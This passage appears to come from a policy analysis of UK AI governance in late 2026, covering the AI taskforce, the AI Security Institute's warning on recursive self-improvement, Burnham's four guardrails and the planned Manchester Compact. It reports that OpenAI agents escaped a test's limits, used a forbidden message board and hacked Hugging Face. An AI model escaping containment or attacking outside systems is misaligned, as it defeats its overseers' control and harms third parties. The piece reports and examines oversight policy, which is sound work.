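The government announced no such powers for the taskforce in July. Coleman and Lawrence expect arguments between departments and think Vallance could handle them tactfully, since he worked on the Oxford-Cambridge corridor. He was also an energy minister until July, so he should know the grid problem well. But Coleman and Lawrence also ask for a protected budget and faster ministerial approval.

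They base this request on the Vaccine Taskforce, but wrongly credit it with the vaccine rollout and with sweeping powers. Their argument for faster approval is stronger than their argument for powers over other departments, because the Vaccine Taskforce did have faster approval.

Coleman and Lawrence think the AI Security Institute is Britain's strongest source of leverage. If the United States and China ever agreed to slow down AI development, each would need to check that the other was not secretly training new models. They suggest that Britain develop the equipment for these checks, buy some of it from British firms and let those firms test it in important infrastructure. They also want to expand the institute's biology laboratory, because the United States and China both worry that AI could be used to make biological weapons. The plan depends on an agreement that may never happen, but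 research on how to check AI developers' claims would also help with the guardrails Burnham proposed in November.

### Safety questions in September and October

In July several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah described the incident in her 4 September letter to Narayan, which the House of Commons published. She asked whether developers had to report such incidents, how thoroughly they tested models before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wanted a reply by 18 September.

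Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, the public agency for high-risk research. ARIA funds a good deal of work on AI, and she called his holding both roles a clear conflict of interest. Clifford had left ARIA by 7 September, when MPs on another committee wrote to Jonathan Reynolds about the controversy (Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026)). His departure resolved his own case but did not answer her wider question of when a conflict becomes too serious to manage by staying out of particular decisions. The same question could arise for the taskforce, whose chair has a relative working for an AI company.

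On 1 October, Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). On 12 October, he gave a speech at Imperial College London that was mostly about protection. He said the world was entering "the age of super intelligence" and that the government's first duty was to keep the country safe.

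Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate. Laws protecting child workers already existed, but the state had no means of enforcing them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that new laws are not enough without expert institutions, and pointed to the AI Security Institute, which has more than a hundred technical experts.

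Unlike the factory inspectors, who had a legal right to enter a mill without its owner's consent, the institute relies on developers' permission to examine their models. Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". This leaves room for a law on frontier models, but it is close to what ministers told peers in March, that they preferred to deal with problems one at a time.

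He also announced that the institute would publish its initial view that afternoon of which technical standards needed progress. He said Britain could not isolate itself from the risks because developers were openly distributing increasingly capable models. For that reason, he said, the Prime Minister had made AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China.

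### Burnham's warning

On Monday 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He said he wanted that day to be the start of "a new conversation about AI". On Saturday he had spoken to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On Sunday the AI Security Institute had sent him a letter. He read two passages from it to the MPs.

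The letter was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without people directing the work. Each new system could help build the next, so progress might become too fast for developers to check what they were making. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, as warning that companies already use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They believed AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee it, but stressed that they "remain highly uncertain". They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

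Burnham told the MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". This was more definite than the institute's letter, but he also read out its words about uncertainty and published the letter in full the same afternoon. Anyone could then compare the Prime Minister's claim with the advice behind it, which had not been possible with SAGE's advice in early 2020.

He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He thought AI tools had probably made the attack on the DWP possible, judging by its speed and nature, though the investigation had not finished.

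The figure is good evidence that criminals are using AI more, but it does not show that AI is close to improving itself. The two dangers also need different responses. Departments can protect themselves from hackers by repairing software, keeping backups and training staff. If a developer lost control of a system it was building, those measures would not help, and the main protection would be someone able to check the work and stop it in time.

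### The four guardrails

Burnham called for international agreement on what he called four guardrails:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
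- **Good use:** developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Control is the hardest to turn into a rule. A government can require a developer to keep a system under control, but according to the institute, nobody has shown that existing techniques will do this for much more capable models. A usable rule would have to specify what evidence a developer must produce before training or releasing a model, and what happens if the developer can't produce it.

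Transparency is easier to write into law. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as energy and water companies, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that fail to comply. A similar duty for AI developers would need a definition of an incident. The definition would presumably cover the escape of OpenAI's agents, but ministers would have to decide whether to include an attempted escape that the developer stopped.

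Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. As an example of why this could matter, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how it used AI to keep AI safe. A check does little for public confidence if the company decides which results people can read, even though it may have good reasons to protect commercial or security secrets. Inspectors based at the company could at least see the full evidence, provided they did not depend on the company for pay or access.

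The fourth guardrail may be the hardest for countries to agree on. Burnham wanted developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Taken literally, that would restrict open models, because a developer cannot choose who uses a model that anyone can download. Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to rely on open models if it loses access to American models, so the government may have to decide how capable an open model can be before it is too dangerous to publish.

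Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed a report MPs had published a fortnight earlier. He also asked whether the companies would accept them. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had become worried and wanted governments to intervene. Public support from companies would be better evidence of acceptance once the rules were specific enough to burden them.

### The Manchester Compact

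Burnham hopes to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. Britain takes over from the United States at the Miami meeting, and Burnham will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that wanted their models independently evaluated.

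The G20 has the advantage of including both countries whose companies build the most capable models. But it cannot enforce its agreements, and it works by consensus, so any member can hold out for weaker wording. A compact could still be useful if it led governments to adopt the same tests and reporting rules in their own laws.

The timetable is a more serious problem. The institute warned in its letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If that is right, a summit a year away could come too late to affect the systems that worried Burnham. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. Britain could also apply the guardrails at home before other countries agreed to them, though it has much less influence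 over companies whose main laboratories are in America.

### The AI Cabinet committee

Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair. The government wants it to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who make decisions for the whole Cabinet, and other ministers must support those decisions.

This gives the committee an authority that the taskforce lacks. If the committee decided that every department should use a certain tool, a secretary of state who objected would be resisting a government decision and would have to change Burnham's mind or give way. The committee could also settle disputes between Louise Haigh, Reynolds and Lisa Nandy, who divide the work on AI.

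The Prime Minister's Office did not mention the taskforce or Vallance in its statement, or explain how the committee and the taskforce would work together. The most natural arrangement would be for the taskforce to prepare papers for the committee and then make sure departments carried out its decisions. That would strengthen the taskforce, because its proposals would reach the ministers who control the money. It could also make the taskforce less independent if ministers began to set its priorities at each meeting.

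Alternatively, the committee could take over the strategy and leave the taskforce with AI adoption. The taskforce's remit covers both the direction and the implementation of the strategy, so if ministers now set the direction, only implementation remains. Officials elsewhere in the Cabinet Office could support the committee on safety, using the AI Security Institute's advice, while the taskforce concentrated on hospitals, schools and benefits offices.

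Vallance's position would change in either case. He is not a minister, so he could attend only by invitation and would not share in the committee's decisions. His direct access to Burnham might matter less if the Prime Minister heard regularly from the ministers responsible, but it might equally matter more, since a committee's chair often needs private advice on whether its papers are any good.

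The AI committee could be the single "docking point" in government for technical advice that Vallance had wanted for SAGE. For that to work, the government would have to decide whether that advice comes from the institute, Jade Leung, Vallance or the new adviser it promised Burnham in September.

### Money and law

The £500 million in the Budget came on top of £200 million in the last spending review. Burnham's office gave no breakdown of the new sum between testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting local services, and did not say what period it covered. Even a tenth of the new money would almost match the AI Security Institute's planned budget of £60 million a year. But if most of it went to schools, hospitals and councils, which number in the tens of thousands, each would get little.

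The government announced the money for testing and protection, and did not mention the broader improvement of public services that it had promised in July. The money is also not a budget for the taskforce, although some of it may pay for work the taskforce supports.

Burnham proposed less change to the law. The government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the amendment would only commit ministers to review whether the bill's rules should apply to government services. The bill already covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It is odd that, after an attack on a government department, the government would still be deciding whether its own services should meet the standards it sets for water companies. The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

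None of this would regulate the development of frontier models. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that "Principles are not laws". He also noted how far Prime Minister Burnham had moved from his earlier statement that he needed persuading to have a Cabinet minister for AI. A law passed before it is ready could do harm, but the government would need some legal power to make the independent checks compulsory, and drafting that power takes time even when ministers agree on it.

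### A priority for government

Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary until July, published her own criticism on 30 November, hours before Burnham spoke. She wrote that AI had to be a top priority for government and that "This has not been the case so far" (Kendall (2026), in *Prepare or decline*). She wanted AI included in every part of the government's ten-year plan and the next spending review.

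Kendall had run the department responsible for AI for much of the previous year, so she knows the subject well, but her criticism applies partly to a government in which she served. Burnham's announcements that afternoon addressed some of it, because a prime minister who chairs a committee on AI and raises it with the G20 is treating it as a priority. The announcements did less to address her economic argument that Britain had missed the opportunities of the internet and could fall behind again. She credited businesses' investment in AI with some of the economy's recent growth and wanted the government to plan for more.

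In December the Institute for Government also addressed preparation, in a comment titled *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. In July Narayan had talked about using AI to reindustrialise the country, but by December he was advising people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" in case an attack put their first one out of action.

The aims Burnham set in July are still in place. He told MPs that AI could bring huge gains in health research and productivity within a decade, and he did not want them to think that "all is doom". The government was already paying attention to safety in July, when it moved the AI Security Institute to the centre of government. But by December, Burnham's own time and the new money were going mainly to risks that the taskforce's published remit does not mention.
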